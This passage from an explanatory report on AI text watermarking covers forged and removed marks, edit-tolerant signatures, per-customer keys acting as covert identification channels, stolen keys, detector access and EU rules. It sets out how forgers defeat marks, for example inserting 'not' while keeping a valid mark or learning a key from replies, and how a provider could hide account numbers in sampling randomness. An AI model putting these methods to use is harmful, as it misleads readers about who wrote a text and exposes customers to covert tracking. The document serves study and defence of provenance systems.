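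An and colleagues judged quality by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another language model. A text can be fluent and predictable without saying what the forger wanted. When Huang and colleagues retested DITTO on one green-list scheme, the detector flagged 94% of the forgeries, but only 56% were both flagged and faithful to the original meaning. With the smallest of their forging models, 7.5% met both conditions.

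RLSpoofer succeeded 62% of the time against a distortion-free watermark after training on 100 examples, few enough for a forger to collect without attracting attention. The result is fragile, though, because success fell from about 61% to 25% when Huang and colleagues doubled the number of examples. Their PMark figures are also hard to interpret, since a comparison method that never exceeded 8% against the green lists scored up to 25% on PMark. Some of those apparent successes may be false alarms by PMark's detector.

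In a small check for MarkSec, Li and colleagues made 100 forgeries against each of four versions of the green list. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of them, but only 56% to 80% of genuinely marked texts, apparently because forgers can make the signal stronger than it is in genuine text. However, only about half the forgeries were also of acceptable quality, and the method relied on token probabilities that a commercial service may not disclose.

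Li and colleagues also tested the 2024 method, and the detector accepted at most 1% of its forgeries. In tests by An and colleagues, the detector accepted 10% to 42%. The reported rate in the original experiments was over 80%. These studies used different models, training texts and standards of success, so a forging rate, like a detection rate, means little without the test conditions.

None of these experiments forged the mark of a deployed product such as Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues left out SynthID-Text, and MarkSec tested it only for removal. All the studies predate textGrain, TextSeal2 and Keyrings, so it is unknown how easily someone could forge those marks.

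### Traces of a forgery

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, found that learning-based forgeries leave statistical traces, which may distinguish them from genuine marks. A plausible reason is that the real key favours some words after every run of tokens, while a forger learns these preferences only for runs that were common in the training examples. The forged signal should therefore be weaker after unusual phrases than after common ones.

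With 3,000 tokens to examine, their test caught over 90% of forgeries while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine texts. It did much worse on short texts. The forgeries of SynthID-Text averaged about 450 tokens, so an investigator would need roughly seven from the same source to reach 3,000. A company could use the test to show that someone was running a forging campaign, but it would be less useful against a single fake statement.

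Another possible defence for SynthID-Text is an alternative detector that also learns the marked model's writing style. Jovanović and colleagues found that it reduced forging success to 5%. A forger normally writes with a different model, so the style doesn't match. But this detector gives a weaker statistical guarantee against false positives, and it partly brings back the reliance on style that watermarks were supposed to avoid.

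### One inserted "not"

Looking for traces of learning doesn't help detect piggyback forgery, because the mark is real. For example, suppose a marked passage of 200 tokens has 130 green ones, which gives a score of *z* = 4.2, and someone changes its sentence "The new vaccine is safe for young children" to "The new vaccine is not safe for young children."

In a green-list scheme that looks back one token, the edit affects two scores. The detector has to score the new word "not", and it has to score "safe" again because a different word now comes before it. At worst, "not" is red and "safe" changes from green to red. That leaves 129 green tokens out of 201:

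$$z = \frac{129 - 100.5}{\sqrt{201 \times 0.25}} \approx 4.02$$

This is still above the threshold of 4. The detector would attribute to the company's model the opposite of what the model wrote.

Inserting "very" would affect the same two scores. A detector that only counts favoured words cannot tell a harmless edit from one that reverses the meaning. The provider could raise the threshold so that adding a single word made the mark undetectable, but then correcting a typing error could also make it undetectable. Pang (2024), who studied simple attacks on common designs, concludes that ordinary design choices leave watermarks open to removal or forgery and force fundamental trade-offs on providers.

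Learning-based forgery creates a similar trade-off, because a longer look-back makes the mark harder to forge but easier to remove. In tests by Jovanović and colleagues, lengthening the look-back by one token cut forging success against a green list from 82% to 15%, presumably because the forger had to learn preferences for many more combinations of tokens. But plain paraphrasing then removed the mark more than 90% of the time, compared with 26% or less for the green lists that were easier to forge.

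### Signatures that tolerate edits

Lin and colleagues constructed a watermark that is provably both robust and unforgeable. Write Φ(*z*, *y*) = 1 if the text *z* is close to some part of the reply *y*. Except with negligible probability,

$$\mathrm{Detect}(z) = 1 \iff \Phi(z, y) = 1 \text{ for some reply } y \text{ that the attacker received}$$

A watermark is robust if a lightly edited copy of a reply still counts as marked, and unforgeable if only replies and their lightly edited copies do. An ordinary digital signature would be too strict for this purpose because any change to the text invalidates it, so even a proofread copy would fail.

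Lin and colleagues therefore designed signatures that tolerate some changes. An ordinary signature covers a hash, a short fingerprint of the document that changes completely if one letter changes. Their version uses fingerprints that software can compare to tell whether two texts differ in only a few places. The provider signs the original's fingerprint with a private key. A verifier computes the suspect text's fingerprint and checks that it is close enough to the signed one.

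The wording itself carries these signatures. The model writes in fixed-length blocks and uses robust steganography to hide each block's signature in the next block. A forger can't sign a new fingerprint without the private key. Reusing an old signature fails too, because the fingerprint it covers won't match a substantially different text.

The same fingerprints can help a verifier reconstruct the original, a property that Lin and colleagues call recoverability. A verifier with a signed fingerprint and a close enough copy can calculate where the copy differs from the original. Suppose someone replaces "safe" in the vaccine sentence with "risky". The text still passes, as robustness requires, but the verifier also recovers "safe" and can see that the model wrote the opposite. A stronger form of the guarantee ensures that every recovered passage came from the model.

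Recovery is probably the most useful part of the proposal because it gives a person the evidence to decide questions of attribution. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single rule for closeness could settle them all. They suggest that a teacher could compare a student's essay with the recovered text to judge whether the student had used AI in a permitted way.

The guarantees cover substitutions only. The scheme compares texts position by position, so inserting or deleting a single word, such as "not", would shift everything after it out of line with the original blocks, and the mark might no longer verify. A paraphrase is well beyond what the scheme can tolerate, and an excerpt that begins in the middle of a block may fail to verify even if its wording is unchanged. The proof of unforgeability also does not cover the final block, because no later block carries its signature.

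Another difficulty is that a signature must take up a fixed fraction of the block it protects in order to tolerate a fixed share of substitutions. The text therefore needs a lot of entropy, which makes short answers and computer code poor candidates. Lin and colleagues also give a version that anyone can check with a public key, but the share of changes it tolerates shrinks as the blocks get longer.

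Lin and colleagues prove theorems about the scheme but do not test it on a language model. None of the watermarks that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have described works this way.

### Training a mark to react to harmful edits

Other researchers have tried to make the mark depend on the text's meaning, so that it survives a paraphrase but not a malicious change. An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, train a small model to choose the green list. They reward it when the mark survives paraphrasing, and also when the mark disappears after someone reverses the text's sentiment or inserts hate speech.

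The small model could simply learn to recognise hate speech and give every hateful text a low score, marked or not. To prevent this, the training also makes the same edits to unmarked texts and rewards neutral scores for them. In tests with two language models, the resulting watermark resisted malicious edits better than earlier designs without becoming harder to detect or easier to remove. But an edit can do harm without changing sentiment or adding hate speech, for example by putting a wrong dose in a medical answer.

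*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses two watermarks. The software applies a standard mark to harmless content and switches to a second mark when the content looks malicious. A malicious passage written by the model should therefore carry the second mark, which should be weak or missing if someone added the passage later. This can help show whether harmful words came from the model or from a forger, which a single mark can't do.

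In one test on news-style text, DualGuard scored 0.93 at recognising forged texts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nine other watermarks scored 0.58 or lower, and SynthID-Text was the best of them. DualGuard resisted paraphrasing nearly as well as the plain green list, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.99.

DualGuard is weaker than its average score suggests. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught only 35% of the forgeries, and it caught 82% only when that rate rose to 10%. Few investigations could accept so many false alarms. DualGuard also relies on whether a passage looks malicious, so it might miss a forged sentence like "The new vaccine is not safe for young children", which could appear in an honest report. Lin and colleagues' recovery method would show the verifier any substitution it covers, even if the new words looked harmless.

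### Genuine marks on human writing

A watermark can mislead people even when nobody has forged it, because a model that translates or heavily edits human writing leaves a genuine mark on it. Suppose a historian writes an article in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English. The research and argument are the historian's, but the detector finds only Claude's mark.

Anthropic allows for this by claiming only that a mark indicates Claude may have generated or processed the content. It also warns that people may edit marked text, take excerpts from it or combine it with other material. If a newspaper column contains three paragraphs by Claude and two by its author, finding the mark doesn't show which of them wrote a disputed sentence.

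Unforgeability wouldn't help the historian, because the translation is exactly what Claude wrote and Lin and colleagues' scheme would correctly verify it. The scheme has no access to the Portuguese draft, so the source text it recovered would be Claude's English. The historian would need to produce the draft or a record of the conversation.

It would help someone who reads a marked answer and then writes their own version. Lin and colleagues point out that soundness doesn't protect this person, because their text may still be correlated with the key. Even people who never use a language model may pick up phrases from marked text as it becomes more common. Lin and colleagues don't estimate how often this would cause a false alarm, but under their scheme it shouldn't unless the person's text was close to something the model had written.

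Language models can pick up marks by accident too. As a comparison for DITTO, An and colleagues trained small models on text marked with SynthID-Text without trying to strengthen the signal. In creative writing, the detector flagged 38% to 43% of the models' output, compared with 6% to 15% before training. For book reports, the rate rose only from 7–9% to 11–18%. All the training text was marked, so a company that collected a little marked text from the web would presumably see a much smaller effect. Still, a positive result on another company's model might show only that the model had learned from marked text. If the watermark were unforgeable, a positive result would be good evidence that the model had nearly copied a particular passage.

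## Whether watermark keys create covert channels of their own

A watermark detector's results depend on a secret key, and outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. The worry that this creates a covert channel combines three claims: a key holder can read a signal that nobody else can, a provider could vary the signal to identify the customer who requested each text, and someone who obtained the key could add the watermark to any text.

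### What a single shared key reveals

Reading any watermark that uses a secret key requires that key. When the same key is used for all customers, though, the watermark carries very little information. Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. The company has also publicly disclosed that the watermark exists.

A shared key still lets a provider recognise its model's writing outside its own service, for example in an anonymous leaflet. If the provider has kept its customers' conversations, it could then search them for the same passage and find the account. The records, rather than the watermark, would identify the customer, and the search would work on unmarked text too. But detecting the watermark would show the provider that the search was worth doing. Anthropic's assurance that its mark and key reveal nothing about users doesn't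 rule this out, because it doesn't cover other records.

### A separate key for each customer

A yes-or-no watermark can identify people if the provider gives each of them a different key. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, tested this with up to 16 simulated customers. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote text for all of them from the same pool of prompts, under nine existing watermarks, including green lists and SynthID-Text. An observer with every customer's detector and a list of who had which key ran all the detectors on each text and accepted the highest score if it passed that key's threshold. With every watermark, this identified the right customer for at least 96% of the texts, although none of the texts contained a message.

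The experiment had only 16 customers, and chance matches become a problem with more. Each threshold let through 1% of the texts that belonged to other customers. If the scores were independent, a text from none of the 16 customers would pass at least one threshold about 15% of the time. With a million keys, such a text would match about 10,000 of them by chance. The provider would need a much stricter threshold for each key, and therefore longer texts.

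The extra length is smaller than one might expect. The table gives a best case for unedited text. It assumes an overall false positive rate of 0.1% and 70/30 choices like those in the textGrain example, each of which supplies at most 0.12 bits of evidence.

| Customers to tell apart | Evidence needed | 70/30 choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain mark) | 10 bits | 84 |
| 1,000 | 20 bits | 168 |
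| 1 million | 30 bits | 252 |
| 1 billion | 40 bits | 336 |

Each doubling of the number of customers adds only one bit to the identifier, so identifying one customer in a billion takes about four times as much text as detecting a plain mark. If detecting a plain mark takes a long paragraph, identifying the customer takes about a page.

### Writing an account number into the words

Trying a separate key for every customer would also be slow. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) raised this objection in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, when ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users. Their scheme instead gives each customer a binary number and assigns two keys to each digit position, one for 0 and one for 1. A detector recovers the number by finding which key in each pair fits the marked text. For 180 million users, it has to work out 28 digits instead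 of trying 180 million keys.

The stated purpose of a watermark that identifies the user is to catch people whom ordinary detection can't stop. Cohen and colleagues describe a bot that uses ChatGPT to run romance scams. The victims won't check for watermarks, and if one messaging platform bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. If the watermark identified the scammer's ChatGPT account, the provider could close the account or help the police.

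Cohen and colleagues measure length in blocks, which are stretches of text with enough entropy to carry a plain mark. One surviving block is enough to detect the mark, but recovering a message of *L* bits takes on the order of *L*λ blocks, where λ is the security parameter. With a constant factor of 1, a λ of 100 and a 20-bit account number, that would be 2,000 blocks. The table's figures are far lower, presumably because they account only for chance matches, while the theorem has to hold against every efficient attacker. Short extracts from the marked text are still as easy to detect as before, so a spam filter that doesn't need to identify the user works just as well.

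Several customers might also combine their replies into one document. The scheme can identify at least one of them without accusing an innocent customer, using codes that cryptographers developed to trace pirated films. For *n* customers and *c* > 1 colluders, the number of blocks it needs is

$$k = O\!\left(c^2 \log^2(c)\,\log(n)\,\lambda\right)$$

Going from a million customers to a billion raises this by half. Going from two colluders to four multiplies it by 16.

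Most multi-bit watermark detectors return the highest-scoring message, however weak the evidence. In *CertMark*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) propose a detector that calculates an upper limit on its chance of error and gives no answer if that limit is too high. It splits the message into pieces and compares every possible value of each piece. A 4-bit piece has 15 wrong values, so if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring as high as the winner, the chance that the detector returns a wrong value for that piece is at most 15 in 10,000.

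CertMark is distortion-free, and in tests on two small open models its text was as predictable as unmarked text. Batorski and colleagues find that each additional message bit needs about one more bit of evidence, which agrees with the table. They list a user identifier and a model version as possible messages.

Even a correctly recovered number identifies only an account, and the customer may have requested a harmless answer that somebody else copied, altered and published. The vaccine sentence in the discussion of forgery still carried a detectable mark after a single "not" was inserted, so a mark containing an account number could link an innocent customer to the false version. CertMark's limit on error doesn't cover this case, because the detector would have read the number correctly.

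### Recognising a customer without any key

Per-customer keys may also let outsiders identify customers without seeing a key. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on texts with green-list watermarks, labeled by customer, then tested whether it could identify the customers behind new texts. With 100 training texts for each of 16 customers, it was right 11.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. With 4,000 texts each, it was right 73% of the time, and the correct customer was among its top three choices 90% of the time.

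When all the customers shared one key, accuracy fell to near chance, as it did without a watermark. The different keys therefore made the customers recognisable. But few people publish 4,000 texts under their own name, and Aremu and colleagues tried only one text watermark in this part of the study. They suspect that distortion-free and undetectable designs would give outsiders less to learn from, but they haven't tested this.

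Searching for one particular person's texts is also unreliable when those texts are rare. A version of the classifier trained on a single target recognised all 100 of that customer's texts, but it also wrongly attributed 48 of 1,500 other texts (3.2%) to the same person. If the target had written one in every thousand texts an observer checked, the classifier would wrongly flag about 32 texts for each one it correctly identified.

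### What companies say about identification

Anthropic states that neither its mark nor its key would reveal a user, which covers more than what its detector displays. If this is accurate, even an employee or a thief who had the key could not use it to identify customers.

A promise about what a tool reports is weaker than one about what the mark contains, because the tool can leave information out. OpenAI says its public checker for images and audio "does not identify who created the content". That statement isn't about textGrain, and it would still be true if the checker read an account number but didn't show it to the user. There is no reason to think OpenAI's checker does this, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

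The number of keys a company uses is poor evidence for or against a covert channel. Mistral picks a hidden keyring for each request and says it does this to vary its answers. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) gives the same reason for Meta's two keys, while *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein et al., 2025) uses several keys to make forgery harder. Nothing public suggests that Mistral uses keyrings to identify anyone. A keyring drawn afresh for each request would be useless for tracking a customer, since the same person would keep getting different ones. Even if Mistral assigned keyrings permanently, the most it has tried is 64, which could only sort customers into 64 groups.

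Readers without the key can't tell what a text's watermark encodes, because well-hidden messages look alike. For CertMark, Batorski and colleagues prove that a given text is equally likely to be generated whether its watermark encodes a model version or an account number, though the proof covers only a single text and assumes the pseudorandom function is truly random.

Testers might learn more by comparing many texts. They could send the same prompts from several accounts and train a classifier to tell the accounts apart, as Aremu and colleagues did. If the classifier did much better than chance, something in the wording would depend on the account, though that might be a personalisation feature rather than a key. A result near chance would be less informative, because the provider might be marking only a few selected accounts or using a scheme whose patterns a classifier can't learn.

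### Why unchecked randomness leaves room for a message

Simmons, who described the prisoners and the warden, came to the subject through arms control. In 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each report needed a signature that the Soviet side could trust. Simmons realised that ten bits hidden in the signatures would be enough to reveal which silo a report came from, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos. He called this kind of hidden route a subliminal channel.

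Cryptographers later studied a broader version of the problem, which they call an algorithm-substitution attack. Someone replaces encryption software with a version whose output looks normal but leaks the secret key through choices that should be random. One defence is to remove these choices, so each input has a single correct output that an inspector can recompute.

Text from a language model has far more room for hidden data than Simmons's signatures did. In the earlier example of a text with 200 bits of entropy, a 12% watermark budget left 176 bits unused, and an account number for a billion customers needs only 30. Any company that runs a model for other people can use that room without a watermark, because it controls the sampler. In that sense, watermark keys don't create the channel, but an announced watermark gives the provider an innocent explanation for any keyed pattern that researchers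 find.

A provider can already record which account made each request, but Aremu and colleagues argue that those records stay with the provider, while a watermark travels with the text. An authority that obtained the detectors and the list of keys for one investigation could keep identifying the same customers' texts afterwards without asking the provider again. They present this as a hypothetical and report no actual misuse. The argument is convincing for authorities and other third parties but weaker for the provider itself, which would usually find its own records easier to use than a hidden number.

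### What a stolen key would allow

In the designs that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have described, the same secret key embeds and detects the watermark. Someone who obtained the key and knew the design could therefore use it with another model to produce watermarked text on any subject. They wouldn't have to collect thousands of replies, as the forgers of SynthID-Text did. The test for learned forgeries would probably miss this text, because the thief would have the watermark's real preferences for every sequence of tokens, common or rare.

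Someone who stole the key would also have a private detector, and could rewrite a marked text until the signal disappeared without any company seeing or limiting their attempts. If customers had separate keys and the thief also obtained the list of who had which, they could identify the people behind anonymous texts. With a shared key, the thief could learn only that the model was involved, which is a good reason to prefer one.

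Replacing a stolen key protects only new text. The provider has to keep the old key to recognise what its model wrote before the theft, but the thief can keep using that key too. A watermark contains no trustworthy date unless the designer adds one, so a positive result under the old key would mean little without other evidence that the text existed before the theft. This is an inference from how the marks work, as no provider has reported losing a key.

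According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, organisations that run its models on their own computers must supply their own watermark secrets and keep them to recognise past marks. Because the secrets are separate, one theft doesn't compromise everyone. But each organisation's mark is also distinct, so anyone who obtained an organisation's secret and knew whose it was could trace text to that organisation, though not to a particular employee.

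### Who can use the detectors now

As of early December 2026, Anthropic offers text detection only as a private preview. Eligible regulators, researchers, journalists and other groups can apply through a request form. Some businesses also have access so they can check their own Claude output where the law requires it. The company plans to admit more users over time. Anyone can already use its free checker for signed labels on files.

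OpenAI likewise limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Mistral did the opposite on 2 December, when it opened a web page and an API that check for its watermarks. If a teacher accuses a student of using Mistral's model, the student can run the same check as the teacher.

Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, describes AI labs as keeping both keys and detectors under tight control. The key must stay secret because anyone who has it can forge the mark. There is less reason to restrict a detector that runs on the provider's own servers, since its users see only the result. The main risk is that people will use those results to remove or imitate a mark. A provider can reduce this risk and still keep the detector public, for instance by limiting how many checks each person can make or by hiding the exact score, though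 both measures also make the detector less useful to honest people.

A detector on a company's server also creates a privacy problem, because users have to send the company the text they want to check. This could matter to a newspaper with a leaked memo. Mistral says it doesn't retain the files it analyses (Williams, 2026, *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*), but outsiders can't easily check that promise either.

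### How outsiders could check a provider's promises

Publishing the code is the easiest remedy. Mistral made a watermarking system open source in the summer of 2026, before it introduced Keyrings, and Meta has released TextSeal2. Specialists can check such code for mistakes or an undisclosed message field. But the key is an input to the program, so the same code could run with one key for everybody or a different key for each account. Published code also doesn't prove that the company's servers run that version. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not published Claude's exact production settings. Even those settings wouldn't show whether accounts get different keys unless they included how the company assigns them.

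If anyone can run the detector, readers don't have to trust a provider's verdict. With embedded signatures like those of Fairoze and colleagues, readers can test a text on their own computers without uploading it, and running the detector doesn't give them the means to forge a signature. The text has to be long, though, because a signature takes up hundreds of tokens. Public detection also lets people who want to remove the mark test their edits as often as they like. And an employer could screen every application letter for model use, including letters from people who used a model only to correct their English.

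A public signature doesn't rule out a hidden message either. Many signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same document, and Simmons realised that the choice between them can carry information. A method that allows only one valid signature would prevent this, but the rest of the text would still contain random choices that the signature doesn't account for.

Independent auditors could check two things that neither code nor public detection reveals: how the provider generates and assigns keys, and whether the live service's replies match what its software should produce. Comparing replies is easiest with plain Gumbel-max, where the key, the prompt and the model determine every word, so an unexpected word would need an explanation. Newer designs use fresh randomness to vary their answers, and a dishonest provider could hide a message in it. This makes them harder to check unless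 the provider records the random numbers for the auditors. Even with those records, small computing differences could change a word when there is no hidden message.

Auditors who can see the keys become a security risk, because they could leak the keys or use them. Restricting auditors to the provider's machines would reduce that risk but make them more dependent on the company they were checking. An audit also describes the system only at the time it is done, and the provider could assign keys differently a week later.

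Aremu and colleagues want providers to disclose how many customers share each key, how long a key stays with the same customers, and who can use the detectors and the list of keys. They also want watermark tests to report how often observers can identify customers, as well as detect the mark. Changing keys regularly makes customers harder to track over time, but only if the observer can't get the records linking old keys to new ones. According to Aremu and colleagues, the EU's code of practice already limits the purpose of detection services and how long they may keep data, and California restricts the disclosure of personal provenance data. They argue that such limits should also cover repeated attempts to identify the same customer, and that people should be able to contest those attempts.

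## What rules on AI-generated text can infer from detection

The limits on detection services that Aremu and colleagues mention are part of a wider set of European rules, whose main purpose is to make companies mark the output of their AI systems. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark output, including text, in a machine-readable format and to make it detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated". The article does not specify what a teacher, an editor, a judge or a platform may conclude from the mark.

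### What the AI Act requires

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems entering the European market from that date. An amending law, which Ball (2026) identifies in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave older systems until 2 December. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

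The Act requires marking and detection methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for cost and the limits of each type of content. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) cites the European Commission's example of grammar correction. The Act doesn't define an assistive purpose, so it is unclear what else the exemption covers.

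Under Article 50(4), anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has a separate duty to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. AI-written novels and marketing copy need no label under this rule, but an unreviewed AI summary of a news article on a newspaper's website does.

### The Code of Practice

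Most large providers intend to comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Search Engine Journal lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that signed the section for providers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says on its WSGR Data Advisor site that complying with the Code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act, while companies that choose another method have to prove it is as good. But the Code's own text says adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

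For free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, the main provisions are these:

| Subject | What signatories must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Watermark text from about 200 tokens upwards | The drafters expect the threshold to fall as methods improve |
| Layers | Apply one layer, the watermark | Text inside a PDF, Word or HTML file also needs signed metadata |
| Access | Offer a free detector, normally open to the public | They may restrict text detection to verified experts until methods improve |
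| Robustness | Make marks withstand word substitution, paraphrase, repeated translation and deliberate attacks | Only "to the extent technically feasible" |
| Privacy | Use submitted text only for detection and delete it immediately | They may process limited data for purposes such as security, but not keep a verbatim copy |
| Interoperability | Connect their detectors through a common solution by 2 February 2027 | They can choose among several methods |

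Plain text gets a single layer because it can't carry metadata. The glossary's boundary between containers and free-form text is a little odd, though, because it counts an HTML file as a container and the text shown on a website as free-form, so a web page seems to be both.

The Code claims only "a basic level of reliability" at 200 tokens. That fairly describes textGrain, which missed about one in five psychology passages of that length in OpenAI's tests. The robustness requirement is much more ambitious because it treats paraphrasing as ordinary processing, like cropping a photograph, although a competent rewrite removes most text watermarks. The requirement is realistic only because of its wording on technical feasibility.

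The Code requires signatories to show "low error rates" on varied samples, including text that their systems didn't produce, but it sets no maximum. They may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Two signatories could therefore both comply even if one wrongly flags a hundred times as many texts as the other. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, but the Code doesn't expressly require signatories to publish it.

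Anyone who runs a check can request a digitally signed copy of the result, with a timestamp and a hash of the text. The signed copy is useful because the provider has to delete the text. A school that accuses a student could hand over the signed result, and the student could use the hash to confirm that it refers to the essay they submitted. But the Code's list of expert users includes educational organisations and not the people they accuse, so a student might be unable to repeat the test. The investor Bill Gurley made a similar objection in August, arguing that if only Anthropic could read its mark, the company would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor".

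### One text and a hundred detectors

A detector normally recognises only its own provider's watermark. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each watermark the output with their own key. Someone who finds a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that checkers currently have to try the systems one by one.

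The Code offers three main solutions. Companies can adopt a standard method for sending queries to the right detector, build a shared detector, or add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use. In plain text, a signpost would have to be part of the wording or consist of invisible characters. Distinguishing a hundred detectors takes about 7 bits, which a long passage can hold. But because the signpost is public, anyone who tries to delete it can check whether they have succeeded.

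Querying every detector also produces more false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts and their errors are independent, six detectors together flag about 6% of them, and a hundred flag 63%. To keep that rate low, a shared service would have to make each detector much stricter, so it would miss more marked texts.

### What the Commission's expert found

The Commission also paid for an independent study of the technology. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, compared watermarking, structural marking, metadata, logging and detection without any mark. He found that each approach came close to meeting at least one of the Act's requirements, but none met them all. Marks that nobody can forge, such as signed metadata, are easy to remove, while those that survive heavy editing are open to forgery because someone can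 change what a text says and leave the mark in place.

Combining signed metadata with a watermark doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can delete the metadata and then alter the text, and the remaining watermark will still point to the provider. Puccetti still recommends the combination for general-purpose systems, since it covers more cases than either method alone. For sensitive documents, such as AI-generated medical reports, he suggests metadata.

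In Puccetti's study, a watermark's "reliability" includes how hard it is to forge. The Code uses the word for how accurately a watermark is detected in unaltered content, and covers forgery under robustness. A watermark that is "reliable" under the Code may therefore still be one that a forger could have added.

He also concludes that no method can be interoperable unless providers and regulators agree on how to cooperate. He proposes, among other options, a central verifier, run by a trusted authority, that first looks for signed metadata and then sends the text to each participating provider's detector. This would make checking text much easier for people, but it would need the stricter thresholds described above.

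### China and California

China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, cover text. They require visible notices on the output of many text-generating services and hidden labels in file metadata, but only encourage watermarks. According to the think tank CEPA, California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and embed disclosures about origin in images, video and audio. The act doesn't cover text. CEPA also reports that the United States has no federal watermarking requirement.

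The European rule still affects text outside Europe. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit marking by region. United Nations University calls this an example of the Brussels Effect, in which companies find it cheaper to follow one market's rule everywhere than to maintain several versions of a product.

### A mark doesn't mean that AI wrote the text

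A detector that wrongly flags 1% of texts sounds as though it must be right 99% of the time. It isn't, because the answer also depends on how many of the texts carry the mark. If *m* is the share of marked texts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged text really carries the mark is

$$P(\text{marked} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{dm}{dm + f(1-m)}$$

Suppose a detector finds 80% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, roughly the rates OpenAI reported for 200-token psychology passages. A school runs it on 10,000 essays, 1,000 of which carry the mark. It flags 800 of those and 90 of the other 9,000, so a flag is right about 90% of the time. If only 100 of the essays are marked, it flags 80 of them and 99 of the others, so a flag is right only about 45% of the time.

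The table repeats the calculation for other cases, always with 80% detection.

| Share of texts marked | Flags that are right, 1% false positives | Flags that are right, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 44% |

Reducing false positives helps far more than detecting more marks. If 1% of texts are marked and the false positive rate is 1%, only about half of the flagged texts would be marked, even if the detector never missed a mark. A stricter threshold would also lower the detection rate, so the right-hand column is somewhat optimistic.

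These figures assume that nobody has edited the text. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were replaced. At that detection rate, a flag would be right about 65% of the time if 10% of texts were marked, and 15% of the time if 1% were, because editing removes most of the correct flags without reducing the number of false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that the stated false positive rate is accurate. An and colleagues measured a rate of about 8% on unmarked book reports when the nominal rate was 1%. At 8%, with 10% of texts marked, a flag would be right only 53% of the time. Models wrote those reports, so the rate for students' essays may be lower. The Next Web pointed out in August that Anthropic had published no error rates for its detector, and called them the number that matters most to a teacher or editor.

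How far a flag can be trusted also depends on how texts are chosen for checking. A teacher who tests only an essay that already looks suspicious, and has perhaps an even chance of being watermarked, can trust a flag much more than one who scans the whole year group. Routine scanning can produce false alarms even where nobody has used AI. In a class of 30 with no watermarked essays, there is about a 26% chance that the detector flags at least one.

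Even a correct flag doesn't show who wrote the text, since a person may have done all the work except choosing the final words, as with the historian's translated article. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns communications teams that a press release that a person drafted could carry an AI signature after Claude cleans up, translates or formats it.

The exception for standard editing doesn't prevent this, because Anthropic marks output at the model level, whatever the user asked for. A grammar check usually leaves no detectable mark, so the result happens to match the law. A translation carries a full-strength mark, even though a translator might reasonably regard the model as an assistant.

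Courts could face the same difficulty with copyright. The software trainer John Crickett asked whether a mark in code would complicate a copyright claim that requires the author to show human input. A detectable mark would be evidence that the model had contributed something, but poor evidence of who designed the program, because the mark might be mostly in the comments.

### A clean result doesn't mean that a person did

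A clean result is strong evidence that an essay lacks the mark, but weaker evidence that a person wrote it. In the school where 10% of essays are marked, 9,110 essays get a clean result and only 200 of them carry the mark, so the result is correct nearly 98% of the time. However, the detector can't identify essays from models that don't use this mark.

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 essays are machine-written, half by a model with the mark and half by other models. The detector gives a clean result for 200 of the first group, 990 of the second and 7,920 of the human essays. About 13% of the essays with a clean result are machine-written, compared with 20% of all the essays, so a clean result makes human authorship only a little more likely. If editing reduced the detection rate for marked essays to 17%, the 13% would rise to nearly 19%, and a clean result would be almost no evidence of human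 authorship.

A detector may find no watermark in a text for many innocent reasons. The text may be shorter than 200 tokens, it may be mathematics, or it may come from ChatGPT outside the European Union, where OpenAI doesn't mark text by default. CREATe, a university research centre, expects text watermarks both to include too much and to miss too much even when nobody is attacking them.

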